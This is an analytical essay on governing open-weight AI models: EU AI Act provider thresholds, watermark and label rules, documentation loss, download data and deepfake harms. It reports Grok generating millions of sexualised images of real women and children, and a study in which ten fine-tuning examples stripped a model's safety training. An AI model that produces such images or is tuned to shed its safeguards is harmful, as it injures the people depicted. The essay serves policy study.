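
The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases. It presents the high threshold as support for innovation, since most developers can build on existing models without taking on a provider's paperwork. According to the guidelines, few modifications currently meet the threshold, but more are expected to as modifiers use more computation.

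### Computation is a poor measure of danger

The criterion suits the documentation and copyright duties fairly well. Someone who trains a model on trillions more tokens has used a lot of new material, which copyright holders and companies that build on the model have reason to want to know about. The criterion does not measure whether the model has become more dangerous.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. If each example were 1,000 tokens long and the training went through them five times, the same attack on a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 2 × 10^16 FLOP, or 1/200 of what the company used on its documents. A compute threshold low enough to cover the attack would also cover the company and almost everyone else who fine-tunes a language model.

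The numbers are similar for image models. A graphics card that performs 10^14 operations a second can do at most 9 × 10^16 operations in the 15 minutes it takes to make a LoRA of a real person. Even the lower of the two substitute thresholds is about 370,000 times that number.

Cheap modifications can also make a model more capable. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes a study by Davidson and colleagues of ways to improve a model after its main training. Most of the techniques raised test scores more than using five times as much training computation would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Some techniques, such as better prompts or a program that lets the model act as an agent, involve no further training, so they add nothing to the computation the Commission counts.

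Most small modifications, such as one that makes a model imitate Dutch paintings, are probably harmless. Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", though they thought this might be because harms are hard to trace to a modification. For image models, their assessment looks too cautious, since Hawkins and colleagues found tens of thousands of models on Civitai for generating images of celebrities. Some modifiers also do damage unintentionally, because fine-tuning on innocent data can weaken a model's safeguards.

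### How large is the blind spot?

Gomes calls the result a regulatory blind spot, because the most dangerous modifications need so little computation that they never make the modifier a provider. This is a fair criticism of the one-third criterion, but the rest of the AI Act covers some of what the criterion misses.

The European Commission makes large-scale modifiers responsible partly because the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a big change would affect systemic risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee smaller changes, including the cheap removal of safeguards. But only providers of systemic-risk models have to assess such risks, so the gap is largest for general-purpose models below 10^25 FLOP, which probably include most models that people can run at home.

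A company that builds a fine-tuned model into a product may also have duties under the Act's separate rules for AI systems. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* notes that someone who changes a high-risk system can become a provider. Gomes accepts that the rules for systems can cover some uses of modified models, and adds that businesses deploying them can be liable under EU product liability law. These rules provide much less recourse against a hobbyist who posts a modified model online without selling anything.

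Qi and colleagues' attack also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. When a model is fine-tuned this way, the European Commission considers control of the weights an important factor in deciding who modified it. OpenAI keeps the weights on its servers, so the Commission might treat the modification as OpenAI's own, in which case OpenAI would remain responsible for the result. Someone who makes the same change to downloaded weights controls them and is clearly the modifier, but has used far too little computation to become a provider.

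In its April 2025 consultation, the AI Office assumed that no downstream modification at that time significantly changed systemic risk. That may have been reasonable for the models then available. It becomes harder to defend as downloadable models improve, because an attacker who removes the safeguards from a more capable model can do more harm with it.

### Regulating modifiers or the original developers

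Williams and colleagues consider three ways for governments to deal with risky modifications: regulate the modifiers, require the original developers to guard against what modifiers might do, or rely on existing law and voluntary guidance.

If governments regulated modifiers directly, they could require modifiers to register, update the model's documentation, test for new dangerous abilities or report incidents. They could also forbid certain kinds of training, such as fine-tuning on material about chemical or biological weapons. Regulators could then act against a dangerous modification themselves, and registration would give them a better idea of who is modifying models.

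The main difficulty with placing legal duties on those who modify models is how many of them there are. By late 2023, over 18,000 organisations were using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which allows some modification of models, up from just over 1,000 early that year. Small firms might leave the market or ignore the rules, and regulators would struggle to check every modifier. Modifiers may also be unable to assess the risks properly because they know too little about how the original developer trained the model.

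For these reasons, Williams and colleagues would ideally limit such duties to modifiers who have probably raised the risk to an unacceptable level, and only where a duty would meaningfully reduce it. They want a criterion that tracks risk, is easy to measure, is hard to game and doesn't cover too many people. The amount of computation used is fairly easy to measure, but the ten-example attack shows that it tracks risk badly. A law could instead cover anyone with reason to believe that their modification makes a model unacceptably dangerous. This fits the rule's purpose better, but people would find it harder to tell whether the law covered them, and anonymous uploaders would be the ones deciding whether it applied to them.

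Placing duties on original developers would cover far fewer organisations than placing them on everyone who modifies a model, and most of those developers have more money and staff. The rules could require a developer to test how its model behaves after likely modifications, leave a safety margin for those changes, screen customers, and cut off anyone who fine-tunes the model for a dangerous purpose. But no developer can predict every modification, and if these precautions fail, the regulator may have no power over the modifier.

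Governments could also leave the rules as they are, clarify how tort law (the law on compensation for harm) applies to people who modify models, and publish voluntary guidance. This would keep regulation narrow, but tort law deals with harm that has already happened, and the victim has to find someone to sue.

Williams and colleagues recommend that governments issue voluntary guidance, include downstream risks in any rules for original developers, and be ready to add targeted duties for modifiers who can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. Starting with the original developers makes sense because there are so few of them.

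But the recommendation works better for closed models than for open ones. Many of the proposed duties, such as screening customers and cutting off dangerous ones, require control that a developer gives up when it publishes the weights. If a law required an effective limit on modification, a developer might have to withhold the weights to comply. Williams and colleagues warn that duties on original developers could lead them to restrict their models too much. The hobbyist who imitates Dutch paintings would then lose access along with the people who make sexual deepfakes.

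### Copies, conversions and merged models

The AI Act's rules for AI systems impose duties on importers and distributors as well as providers. The European Commission explains that the Act's rules for general-purpose models cover only the provider. In its example, an employer that buys licences for its staff to use a model already on the EU market is not the provider and doesn't have to check whether the model complies with the Act.

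The Commission has given no similar example for re-uploads, but the same reasoning should apply. Renaming an unchanged copy shouldn't make someone a provider, because a provider must have developed the model and put their name on it. The re-uploader may still break copyright law, the site's rules or the licence, whose terms can get lost as copies spread.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask a provider to recall a dangerous model from the market. The provider can delete its own files, but if an anonymous account posts a copy the next day, the recall doesn't bind the account's owner, because the owner is not a provider.

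Converting a model to a quantised format usually involves no further training, so the person who does it won't come near the Commission's threshold of a third of the original training computation. Quantised files like wikeeyang's can greatly increase the number of people able to run a model at home, but the threshold doesn't take that into account.

Merged models, made by combining the weights of two or more models (for example, by averaging them), are harder to classify. The European Commission counts the computation that went into all the combined weights towards the new model's total. If someone merges two models that each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for a presumption of systemic risk under the Act, even though the merge itself required no training.

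The guidelines don't settle whether the second model's training counts as computation used to modify the first. If it does, the person who merged them has exceeded the one-third criterion and could have all the duties of a systemic-risk provider. If it doesn't, a model that the Act presumes to be a systemic risk may have nobody responsible for assessing it. This is mostly theoretical for now, because hobbyists usually merge fine-tunes of the same base model, and the total hardly changes if regulators count that base only once.

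Distillation means training a new model to imitate a larger one. The developer doesn't have to count the computation used to train the larger model, though computation used to generate private training data with it does count. A distilled model can therefore gain much of the larger model's ability even though little of the larger model's computation counts toward its total.

### When a licence excludes Europe

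Under Meta's use policy for Llama 3.2, which it released in September 2024, individuals who live in the EU and companies based mainly there get no licence for the models that can interpret pictures. The exclusion doesn't apply to people who use a product that contains one of these models, so an American company can build one into an app and offer the app to people in the EU.

Because of this exception, the exclusion probably doesn't keep Meta from being the provider. The European Commission expects a developer that wants to avoid that role to rule out both using the model in the EU and building it into systems meant for the EU market, which Meta did not do. Meta would have until August 2027 to comply, because it released the models before the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect.

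A complete exclusion would move the duties to the company that built the app, which would have to document a model it didn't train and summarise training data it may never have seen. It would also be using the model against the developer's terms. A careful business would probably choose another model, but a hobbyist in Europe could still download a copy from another account.

The Commission's guidance on exclusions covers only models built into AI systems, so it doesn't settle who is responsible for the weights the hobbyist downloads. The developer can point to its licence, and the person who re-uploaded the weights didn't develop them. If both arguments succeed, the model has no provider in the EU. A regulator could reply that the developer supplied the EU market anyway by posting the weights on a public site where Europeans could download them. That argument would be stronger if the developer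 hadn't tried to block European downloads, and much weaker if Europeans could reach only copies that other people had posted.

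## Do labels, watermarks and documentation survive once a model is downloaded?

A disclosure rule can require a hidden mark in everything a model produces, a visible label for the audience, or documents that accompany the model. A company that runs a closed model controls nearly all of this, because it owns the servers that generate the output and the website that describes the model. People who have downloaded the weights control most of it themselves.

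### Who adds each disclosure

Hidden marks come in two main forms, metadata and watermarks. Metadata is information, such as the generator's name, that software stores in the picture's file when saving it. A watermark is a change to the pixels that is too small to see but that a detection program can find. The software that runs the model usually adds the watermark, either while the model is generating the picture or afterward. A developer can also train the model's weights to produce watermarked pictures.

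| Disclosure | When someone adds it | Who controls that step on a closed service | Who controls it once the weights are local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | When software saves the picture | The company running the service | The user |
| Watermark from the surrounding software | During or just after generation | The company running the service | The user |
| Watermark in the weights | During training | The developer | The developer, until someone changes the weights |
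| Visible label | At generation or publication | The company, or whoever posts the picture | Whoever posts the picture |
| Licence and description of the model | When someone publishes the model | The developer | The developer for the original, the uploader for each copy |

Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can disable marking. Marks can also disappear without anyone trying to remove them. Social media sites, for example, often strip metadata from pictures to save bandwidth and protect privacy.

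### Article 50 covers systems, not bare weights

Article 50 of the EU AI Act sets separate duties for hidden marks and visible labels. Providers of systems that generate text, pictures, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect it. Deployers, the people and organisations that use such a system, must tell the audience when a picture, recording or video is a deepfake. They must also label some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

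These duties began on August 2, 2026. Generators already on the market got an extension to December 2, but only for the marking duty, according to a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, *Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026). The maximum fine is the same as for providers of general-purpose models.

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), Article 50 doesn't apply to models published on their own. A set of weights becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as an interface. Black Forest Labs therefore has to mark the pictures its paid service makes, but publishing the weights of FLUX.2 klein doesn't by itself require it to mark anything. A company that builds a picture app on those weights is the app's provider and has to mark the app's output.

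The Act exempts personal, non-professional use, so private users have no labelling duty. The European Commission applies this exemption even to people who post deepfakes on social media in a personal capacity. Someone who regularly earns money from the activity loses the exemption.

In the Commission's example, a family that puts deepfakes on a personal Christmas card doesn't have to label them, but the provider of the generator still has to mark them. So a picture made on a closed service still carries a hidden mark even when the user has no duties. If the family instead runs downloaded weights through a free interface, there may be no provider with that duty, unless the interface itself counts as a system. A website that only displays the picture isn't a deployer either, though the Commission "strongly encouraged" such sites to preserve marks and labels.

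### How the duty for open models became a suggestion

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), written by independent experts, explains how to comply with Article 50. Signing is voluntary, and about 190 companies and organisations had signed by the end of July 2026. The Commission accepts the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

Signatories generally have to mark pictures, audio and video in two ways, with digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because neither is reliable enough alone. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and very short text needs neither. Signatories must also provide a tool, usually free, for detecting the marks.

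The first draft of the code was more demanding than the final version for developers who publish weights. According to JD Supra's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Released*, the draft suggested that these developers encode a mark in the weights during training, so that companies building on the model could comply more easily. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) describes the draft as an attempt to put hard obligations on model developers. During the consultation on the second draft, WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video, asked for stronger requirements for open-weight models. The final code only encourages developers to watermark at the model level.

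The experts had little choice, because a code about complying with Article 50 can't easily add a duty that the article doesn't contain. They also made allowances for open releases. Most signatories must forbid users to tamper with metadata, but those who publish under an open-source licence need only say in the documentation that leaving it intact is good practice. Signatories also don't have to keep the metadata signing key secret where local use makes that impossible. A signature is good evidence of a picture's origin only if nobody else has the key, so signed metadata from a home computer is much weaker evidence than the same metadata from a company's server.

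### California counts users and relies on contracts

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, also took effect on August 2, 2026. It applies to anyone who produces a publicly accessible generative AI system with more than 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026). These providers must offer a free detection tool and put a hidden disclosure in pictures, video and audio that gives the provider's name, the system's version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. A separate law, AB 853, requires large platforms to read this kind of data.

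The threshold is hard to apply to a model that people download, because Black Forest Labs can count the customers of its own service but not the people who run a copy at home. Download figures are a poor substitute. The 187,000 downloads of wikeeyang's fine-tune might include both daily users and people who never opened it, and they leave out copies downloaded from other accounts.

Under SB 942, a provider that licenses its system to another company must require by contract that the company keep the system's ability to add the hidden disclosure. If the provider learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024). The licensee must then stop using the system.

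This works well enough for two companies with a signed agreement, but it doesn't suit the smaller FLUX.2 klein model, which anyone may use under the Apache 2.0 licence. The developer usually doesn't know who the licensees are, and the permission the licence grants is irrevocable.

The legislature has since amended the law through SB 1000, which became law on September 30, 2026, according to CalMatters (2026). The version that the Assembly committee considered in June removed the user threshold, extending the law to all generative AI systems. It also limited providers' duty to act to cases involving "identifiable" licensees and explicitly exempted providers from monitoring what licensees do. If the enacted text kept those changes, more developers must build in marking, but they have no duty to pursue an anonymous account that removes it.

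TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that even the June version left developers to police their licensees, and asked for duties on the licensees themselves. Such duties would help with companies the state can find, but would make little difference when neither the developer nor the state can identify the uploader.

### What image generators did before the duty began

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 popular image generators in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*. They took most of them from the top results for "AI image generation" in Google and Apple's App Store, and added five of the most downloaded models and five trending apps on Hugging Face.

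They asked each generator for at least two pictures, one of "A PhD student" and one that was an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They also read the documentation and any available code, and examined the pictures with detection tools. The figures below are their results, counted by type of generator.

| Type of generator | Tested | Hidden mark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
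| Company using its own model | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Service reaching another company's model through its servers | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Models and apps on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Service offering others' models under its own brand | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| All | 50 | 19 (38%) | 9 (18%) |

These figures overstate how reliably the generators mark their pictures. Five of the 19 with a hidden mark put it on only some pictures, which leaves 14, or 28%, that did so consistently. Twelve of the 19 used metadata, which is easy to lose. Five of the nine with a visible label made it optional or removed it for paying customers, so only four, or 8%, always showed one.

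Stability AI's own website watermarked its pictures, and both Stability AI and Black Forest Labs provide watermarking code with some of their models. Yet Rijsbosch and colleagues found no watermark when they used three Stable Diffusion models and two FLUX models through the standard interface on Hugging Face. The watermarking was probably separate software that nobody had connected to that interface. It seems unlikely that anyone there had tried to defeat a watermark.

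The Hugging Face pictures came from online servers, not home computers, so the study doesn't measure what private users do. Rijsbosch and colleagues may also have missed marks for which no public detector existed, and they lost some metadata when a generator had no download button. Since they ran the tests before Article 50 applied, the results describe habits rather than violations. Repeating the tests now that the extension has ended would show how much the law changed those habits, especially if the researchers also ran the open models on their own machines.

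### Marks in the weights would prevent accidents

Rijsbosch and colleagues found that most services that named their underlying model used a Stability AI or Black Forest Labs model, or a fine-tuned version of one. Only three of the 40 generators outside the Hugging Face group came from a company based in the EU. Like Williams and colleagues, they see an advantage in regulating the few original developers. If developers built robust watermarks into their models, people would have to remove the marks deliberately instead of having to remember to add them.

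The Hugging Face results support this argument. A watermark built into the weights would probably have appeared in those pictures whichever interface produced them, and anyone who downloaded an unchanged copy of the model would get the watermark too. It wouldn't stop someone determined to remove it, but many missing marks seem to result from neglect.

Every identical copy of a model produces the same mark, so an investigator who found the mark in a deepfake could name FLUX as the source but couldn't tell which of its thousands of users made the picture. Further training might also weaken the mark. A new requirement to include one wouldn't affect the unmarked models people have already downloaded.

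It is hard to say in general how often these marks fail. The code of practice describes recognised benchmarks as still to come and lets signatories rely on their own documented tests until then. Its drafters also judged that software for recognising unmarked AI pictures was not yet good enough to meet the Act's requirements.

A missing mark can mislead people who expect AI pictures to have one. Suppose half the pictures in a social media feed come from AI and 38% of those have a detectable mark. Out of 100 pictures, 19 are marked, 31 are unmarked AI pictures and 50 are genuine. A viewer who trusts every unmarked picture is wrong about 31 of 81, or 38%. If generators marked 80% of AI pictures, the viewer would still be wrong about one unmarked picture in six, and would probably be more inclined to trust them. SB 1000's author similarly said that visible labels can imply that everything without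 a label is authentic.

### Licences and descriptions get lost in ordinary use

Documents are supposed to give people information they can't get from a picture or a file of weights. The usual document is a model card, which describes what a model is for, how it performs and where it may fail. Licences can also carry information, because many require people to credit the model's maker.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. It found model cards for 498, licences for 425 and some safety information for 376, but acceptable use policies for only 106.

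The safety figure comes from a keyword search, so a vague warning that a model "may generate harmful content" could count. Chae and colleagues complain that many cards contain little more than this, with no account of how the developer tested the model or when its safeguards fail. A model's download count was almost unrelated to how much safety information its card contained. The developer mattered far more, and Meta and Google wrote more about safety than Alibaba did for its Qwen models. The models studied are also the best known on a site with well over a million, and the rest may well have worse documentation.

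Licence texts are often missing from models, and applications that use those models rarely keep their notices. *Beyond the source code* (Yuskeselieva, 2026) describes an audit by Jewitt and colleagues of 124,278 chains that run from a dataset to a model on Hugging Face and then to an application on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Of the models labelled with a permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, 95.8% lacked the licence text, which these licences require. Even when a model had complete documents, only 5.75% of applications preserved its notice.

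The first figure is less serious than it sounds. Most readers can tell from the tag "apache-2.0" on a page which terms the developer had in mind, and they can find the text in seconds. The missing text matters mainly to a company that may one day have to prove it had permission. The second figure is more serious for disclosure, because the notice names whoever made the model. Without the notice, a user of the application may have no way to find the model card.

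The design of the two sites probably explains part of the loss. Programmers on GitHub usually put a licence file in a project's main folder, whereas people on Hugging Face choose a tag for the model's page. According to Yuskeselieva, 74.2% of applications on GitHub met their licence requirements, compared with single digits on Hugging Face. An application can apparently have its own licence in order and still omit the notice for the model inside it. Another study by Jewitt and colleagues found that 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application dropped all the restrictive terms.

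Chae and colleagues propose a standard "safety card" that would record which earlier models influenced a new one, how the developer trained it to behave safely, and how it performed in safety tests. Those earlier models would include any whose output the developer used as training data, which current cards rarely mention. A hobbyist who fine-tuned a model could then see where its safeguards came from.

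Even a better card can get lost, because it is a separate file that the next uploader may leave out. Chae and colleagues therefore want to combine it with standard use policies and with licences written for open-weight models. Currently, 61.4% of the top 500 models have ordinary permissive licences, which allow few restrictions on use. A new licence could require people to pass on the card, but it might be hard to enforce because these licences rely on copyright. Chae and colleagues think courts may decide that copyright, which requires a human author, doesn't protect weights.

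### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

Large companies also fail to mention where their models come from. On March 19, 2026, Cursor, which makes software for writing code, launched a model called Composer 2 to over a million daily users without mentioning that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Within hours, an independent developer found the connection in the data that Cursor's service sent back.

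One of Cursor's founders said it had been a mistake not to disclose the base model. Moonshot AI didn't complain, and called the arrangement "an authorized commercial partnership". Kimi K2.5's licence requires large commercial users to give credit, but Yuskeselieva leaves open whether Cursor broke it. The two companies seem to have settled the matter between themselves.

Yuskeselieva blames the way companies now deliver models. Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, which runs open models on its own servers and sells access to them. Customers of such a service receive the model's answers but not its files, so the licence that came with the weights stays on the server. This explains why Cursor's users couldn't see which model they were using, but not why Cursor didn't tell them, since the company presumably knew which model it had used and could have added a sentence to the announcement.

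A company can follow both laws on marking and still leave its customers unaware of the original developer. Article 50 is about whether a machine produced something, and the code of practice makes naming the underlying model optional. SB 942 requires the name of the provider and its system, which in this case would be Cursor and Composer 2, and it doesn't apply to text.

### Tracing a model's ancestry

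The independent developer was lucky that Cursor's service revealed the name. Researchers are working on tests that don't need such a slip. Yuskeselieva describes one that Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. It checks whether one model derives from another using only requests and answers, which are available to any paying customer. In trials on more than 600 models, 90–95% of the family connections it reported were correct.

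That is good enough to be useful when somebody already has a suspicion, as in the Cursor case. Searching a whole repository would have the same problem as the count of hidden advertisements on Twitter, because most pairs of models are unrelated. If half the pairs in the trials were related and the test found 90% of those, a precision of 95% would mean that it wrongly flagged about 4.7% of the unrelated pairs.

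Suppose Hugging Face used this test to look for descendants of one model among 10,100 uploads, of which 100 were descendants. The test would find 90 of them and wrongly flag about 470 other uploads, so only about one flag in six would be correct. The site could use the results to decide which uploads to examine more closely, but it would be unfair to remove a model or accuse its maker based on the test alone.

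An investigator also needs to know which parent model to test for and have some access to the suspected descendant. Access is easy if the descendant is a commercial service or a public download, and a positive result could then restore the credit and safety information that somebody left out. The investigator can't query a fine-tune that stays on a home computer.

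## How much AI activity and harm lies outside commercial providers?

Nobody can count the people who run AI models on their own computers, because a downloaded model needn't send anything back to its developer. Researchers can instead count the models on public sites, their downloads, and the abusive images that appear on forums and social media. These figures suggest that much AI activity takes place outside companies' services, but some of the largest estimates of harm concern a chatbot that a well-known company ran on its own servers.

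### Half of all downloads go to a few thousand models

Hugging Face hosted more than 2 million models by late 2025. *Economies of Open Intelligence* analysed its download records from June 2020 to August 2025, when the site hosted 1.88 million models. About a million of those models had fewer than 200 downloads each and together accounted for 2.4% of all downloads. Half of all downloads went to 2,875 models, or about one in 650.

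A rule for the developers of those few thousand models would therefore cover a lot of activity, while a register of everyone who uploads a model would mostly list people whose models hardly anyone uses. But a model with few users can still do some kinds of harm, since one person can use a model that imitates a private individual to hurt that individual.

Among models less than a year old in August 2025, those from unaffiliated individuals had 33.8% of downloads, and those from online or international groups had 23.8%. Chinese developers had 17.1% and American ones 15.8%. The combined 57.6% for individuals and online or international groups overstates how much of the work happens outside companies, because a Chinese company's model downloaded from a repackager counts towards the repackager's share. The most downloaded account that year, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of downloads and mainly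 repackages other developers' models for home computers.

Other counts give Chinese developers a much larger share. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading language models and credited downloads to the organisation that made each model. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion of the 2.04 billion total downloads (56%), and American models had 723 million. The total had grown sixfold in a year. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* puts the Chinese share of Hugging Face downloads over the past year at 41%.

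People increasingly build on Chinese models too. Lambert and Brand found that 70% of new fine-tunes and other adaptations in February 2026 had a Chinese base model, up from 10% in November 2023. They excluded adaptations with five or fewer downloads and copies that were only converted for home use. Most of the growth comes from Alibaba's Qwen model family, which has more than 200,000 derivatives, according to Just Security. If a regulator in Europe or the United States wanted the original developer to document what these fine-tunes inherit, it would usually have to ask a company in China.

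Less information is also available about popular models. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, 79.3% of downloads in 2022 were of models whose developers disclosed what training data was available, compared with 39% in 2025.

### A download is not a use

Hugging Face's public counter records any request for a model's files, including requests from automated software. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically downloads a small model called OPT-125M during routine tests, though very few people otherwise use it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reduces the effect of automated requests by counting at most one download per user per day. For many comparisons, it also ignores downloads of models more than a year old, because many of those downloads come from outdated software.

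Download counts can also be much too low. A company may download a model once and then run it for a million customers. The count also leaves out copies that people get from a friend or from another site, such as ModelScope.

Lambert and Brand compared downloads with figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes its users' requests to models on various companies' servers. OpenRouter counts tokens, which measure how much text the models process. In February 2026 Qwen had 153.6 million downloads, more than twice as many as the next eight major developers combined. But in January DeepSeek and Xiaomi led among open models on OpenRouter, with 31.1% and 27.2% of tokens. Much of Qwen's lead in downloads comes from small models, which suit home computers but are also convenient for automated tests.

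Both measures show the same rise of Chinese models, so downloads are probably good enough for tracking broad trends. They are much less reliable for comparing two models, and useless for estimating how many people run a model at home. OpenRouter's data doesn't help with that estimate either, because it covers only requests sent through OpenRouter.

### Open models on company servers

Commercial rules can apply to open-weight models too. When a cloud company sells access to DeepSeek's model, a law on commercial services can require the company to filter requests, label output or keep records, just as if it had trained the model itself.

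This applies even to some of the models that hosting platforms restrict. Wang and colleagues found that two commercial services offered access to 3,930 of the image models in the study's collection, or about one in six. The services don't publish usage figures, so outsiders don't know how popular these models are. But a regulator could deal with all of these offerings by contacting the two companies, without looking for the people who made the models.

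Developers have their own reasons to keep track of large hosts. Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 under a licence that requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement (Sharma, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, 2026). Moonshot's income from selling access to its models has reportedly tripled since then. Alibaba gives Qwen away partly to attract customers to its cloud business.

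AI use lies outside commercial provision only when people run models on their own machines or use free services that nobody runs as a business. This use must be smaller than all use of open-weight models, but download counts cannot show how much smaller.

### Why people run models themselves

In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run language models on their own hardware. They used software to sort 52,518 posts from March 2023 to January 2025 by topic, then closely read 134 posts and 2,270 comments.

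Many members wanted control and privacy. One used a language model in therapy and needed to keep patients' information on a local machine. Another complained that a company had changed its model without notice and broken their work. Cost mattered to people with a lot of text to process. One member calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home had cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 through the cheapest online service.

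Some members disliked the safety filters on commercial models, which one compared to "a dull knife that can't cut". They wanted models that would write horror stories or take part in erotic role play.

Members also described good reasons to use a commercial service instead. Open models were hard to install and generally less capable, and the hardware was expensive. One member calculated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years to cost less than using OpenAI's models.

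The study covers enthusiasts and doesn't show how common each motive is even among them. It also ends in January 2025, and open models have improved a lot since. Still, most of these motives have nothing to do with escaping a rule, so it would be wrong to treat home use in general as displacement. The people who dislike filters are the most likely to switch if a law made commercial services stricter.

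### What does a release add?

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Suppose people make 1,000 abusive images with a newly published model but would have made 700 of them anyway with Photoshop, an older model or a paid app. The marginal harm of the release is then 300 images.

How much risk an open image model adds depends on what it is compared with, and the right comparison is hard to choose. Hawkins and colleagues point out that people made fake sexual images with Photoshop long before AI image generators existed. The face-swapping programs that came later took considerable skill, so fairly few people made these images, mostly of celebrities. Open image models have added a lot of risk compared with those tools, but one more release may add very little to the risk from models people have already downloaded.

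Both comparisons are legitimate, but for different purposes. The second is right for a developer deciding whether to publish a particular model. It can mislead a legislature, because ten releases may each add little to the one before but together change what an ordinary person can do.

A test by Wang and colleagues gives some idea of what fine-tuning adds. They gave the same 34 harmful prompts to 170 of the specialised models and to the 18 general models they were built on, and had another AI model score the pictures from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The general models averaged 3.07. The specialised ones averaged 3.42 on the kind of content their makers advertised, or 3.49 when the prompts included the special words that activate the added training. By this measure, the general models could already do most of what the specialised ones did. The scores are less informative about deepfakes, where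 an add-on mainly contributes a particular person's face.

A free model's marginal risk also depends on which commercial services are available. *From Celebrities to Anyone* cites research finding that some apps that "nudify" photographs of real people charge as little as $0.06 a picture. A free model that does the same thing adds less harm when such apps are easy to find. If a law shut down the apps, the model's marginal risk would rise.

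### Sexual images of real people

This is the best-measured harm from open models, because the models often have revealing names and the pictures appear on public forums. Hawkins and colleagues found that the 34,439 "Celebrity" models on Civitai had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total. Users uploaded almost 2,400 of these models in December 2024. The researchers also checked a separate set of popular models by hand, and 96% of those that imitated an identifiable person imitated a woman. Not all the targets were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

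These figures count tools, not pictures, and some users presumably wanted ordinary portraits.

Wang and colleagues later found a much lower number. They searched eight sites up to May 2026 and found only 935 models that advertised the likeness of a real person, though they found thousands for other sexual content. Civitai's 2025 ban on such models probably explains part of the difference. The method also explains part of it, because the researchers searched by keyword and would have missed a re-uploaded model with an uninformative name such as "Test model".

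*From Celebrities to Anyone* collected everything posted on one 4chan board over 41 days in early 2026 and used software to identify AI-made sexual content showing real people. It found 15,902 images and 8,203 videos. About 56% showed people who weren't celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research.

Part of that change comes from where researchers looked. One of the main sites in earlier studies allowed only celebrities as targets, whereas users of the 4chan board could ask for anyone. But there is also good reason to expect a real change, because newer tools need fewer pictures. An add-on needs about 20, which are easy to find for an actor, while newer tools can work from a single photograph of a classmate or colleague.

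The study also used a commercial detector to identify which model made each item. The detector attributed 42.4% of the fully generated images to Stable Diffusion models and 15.3% to Flux. Among the videos, it attributed 66.5% to Wan and 7.3% to Hunyuan, two other model families with downloadable weights. The four families together account for about 64% of the items the researchers tried to attribute.

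This is good evidence that open models matter a great deal in actual abuse, at least on one forum, but it doesn't show who ran them. A paid nudification site can use Stable Diffusion or Flux just as a hobbyist can. The detector's attributions are also guesses, and the researchers left out 2,363 altered photographs because the detector often classified them as real.

Commercial services play a large part even among people with the skills to avoid them. *It Takes a Forum*, which covers June to November 2025, found that Grok, a commercial chatbot, accounted for 12.9% of model mentions in a 4chan thread on fake sexual images, compared with 11.7% for Stable Diffusion. It also found people discussing or promoting 54 commercial nudification apps on Reddit, where users tended to be less technical.

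The same study cites more than 30,000 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in 2025 about people trying to generate sexual images of children. People can only report attempts they see, and nobody else sees what someone asks a model running at home to do. These reports are therefore probably good evidence about commercial services but very weak evidence about how those services compare with private use.

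### The Grok images

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X had Grok remove the clothes from photographs of real women and children. Grok belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and is built into X, where anyone could see the results.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok generated between December 29 and January 9. From this sample it estimated that about 3 million of the images were sexualised, including 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The New York Times (2026) made a more conservative estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

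The estimate for children, 0.5% of the total, rests on only about 100 images in the sample. Chance could easily have made that 80 or 120, so the true number could be anywhere from about 18,000 to 28,000 even if the reviewers classified every picture correctly. The gap between 1.8 million and 3 million is too large to be due to chance. The higher figure includes men and children and comes from a broader analysis. Neither estimate measures how many of the people pictured had consented.

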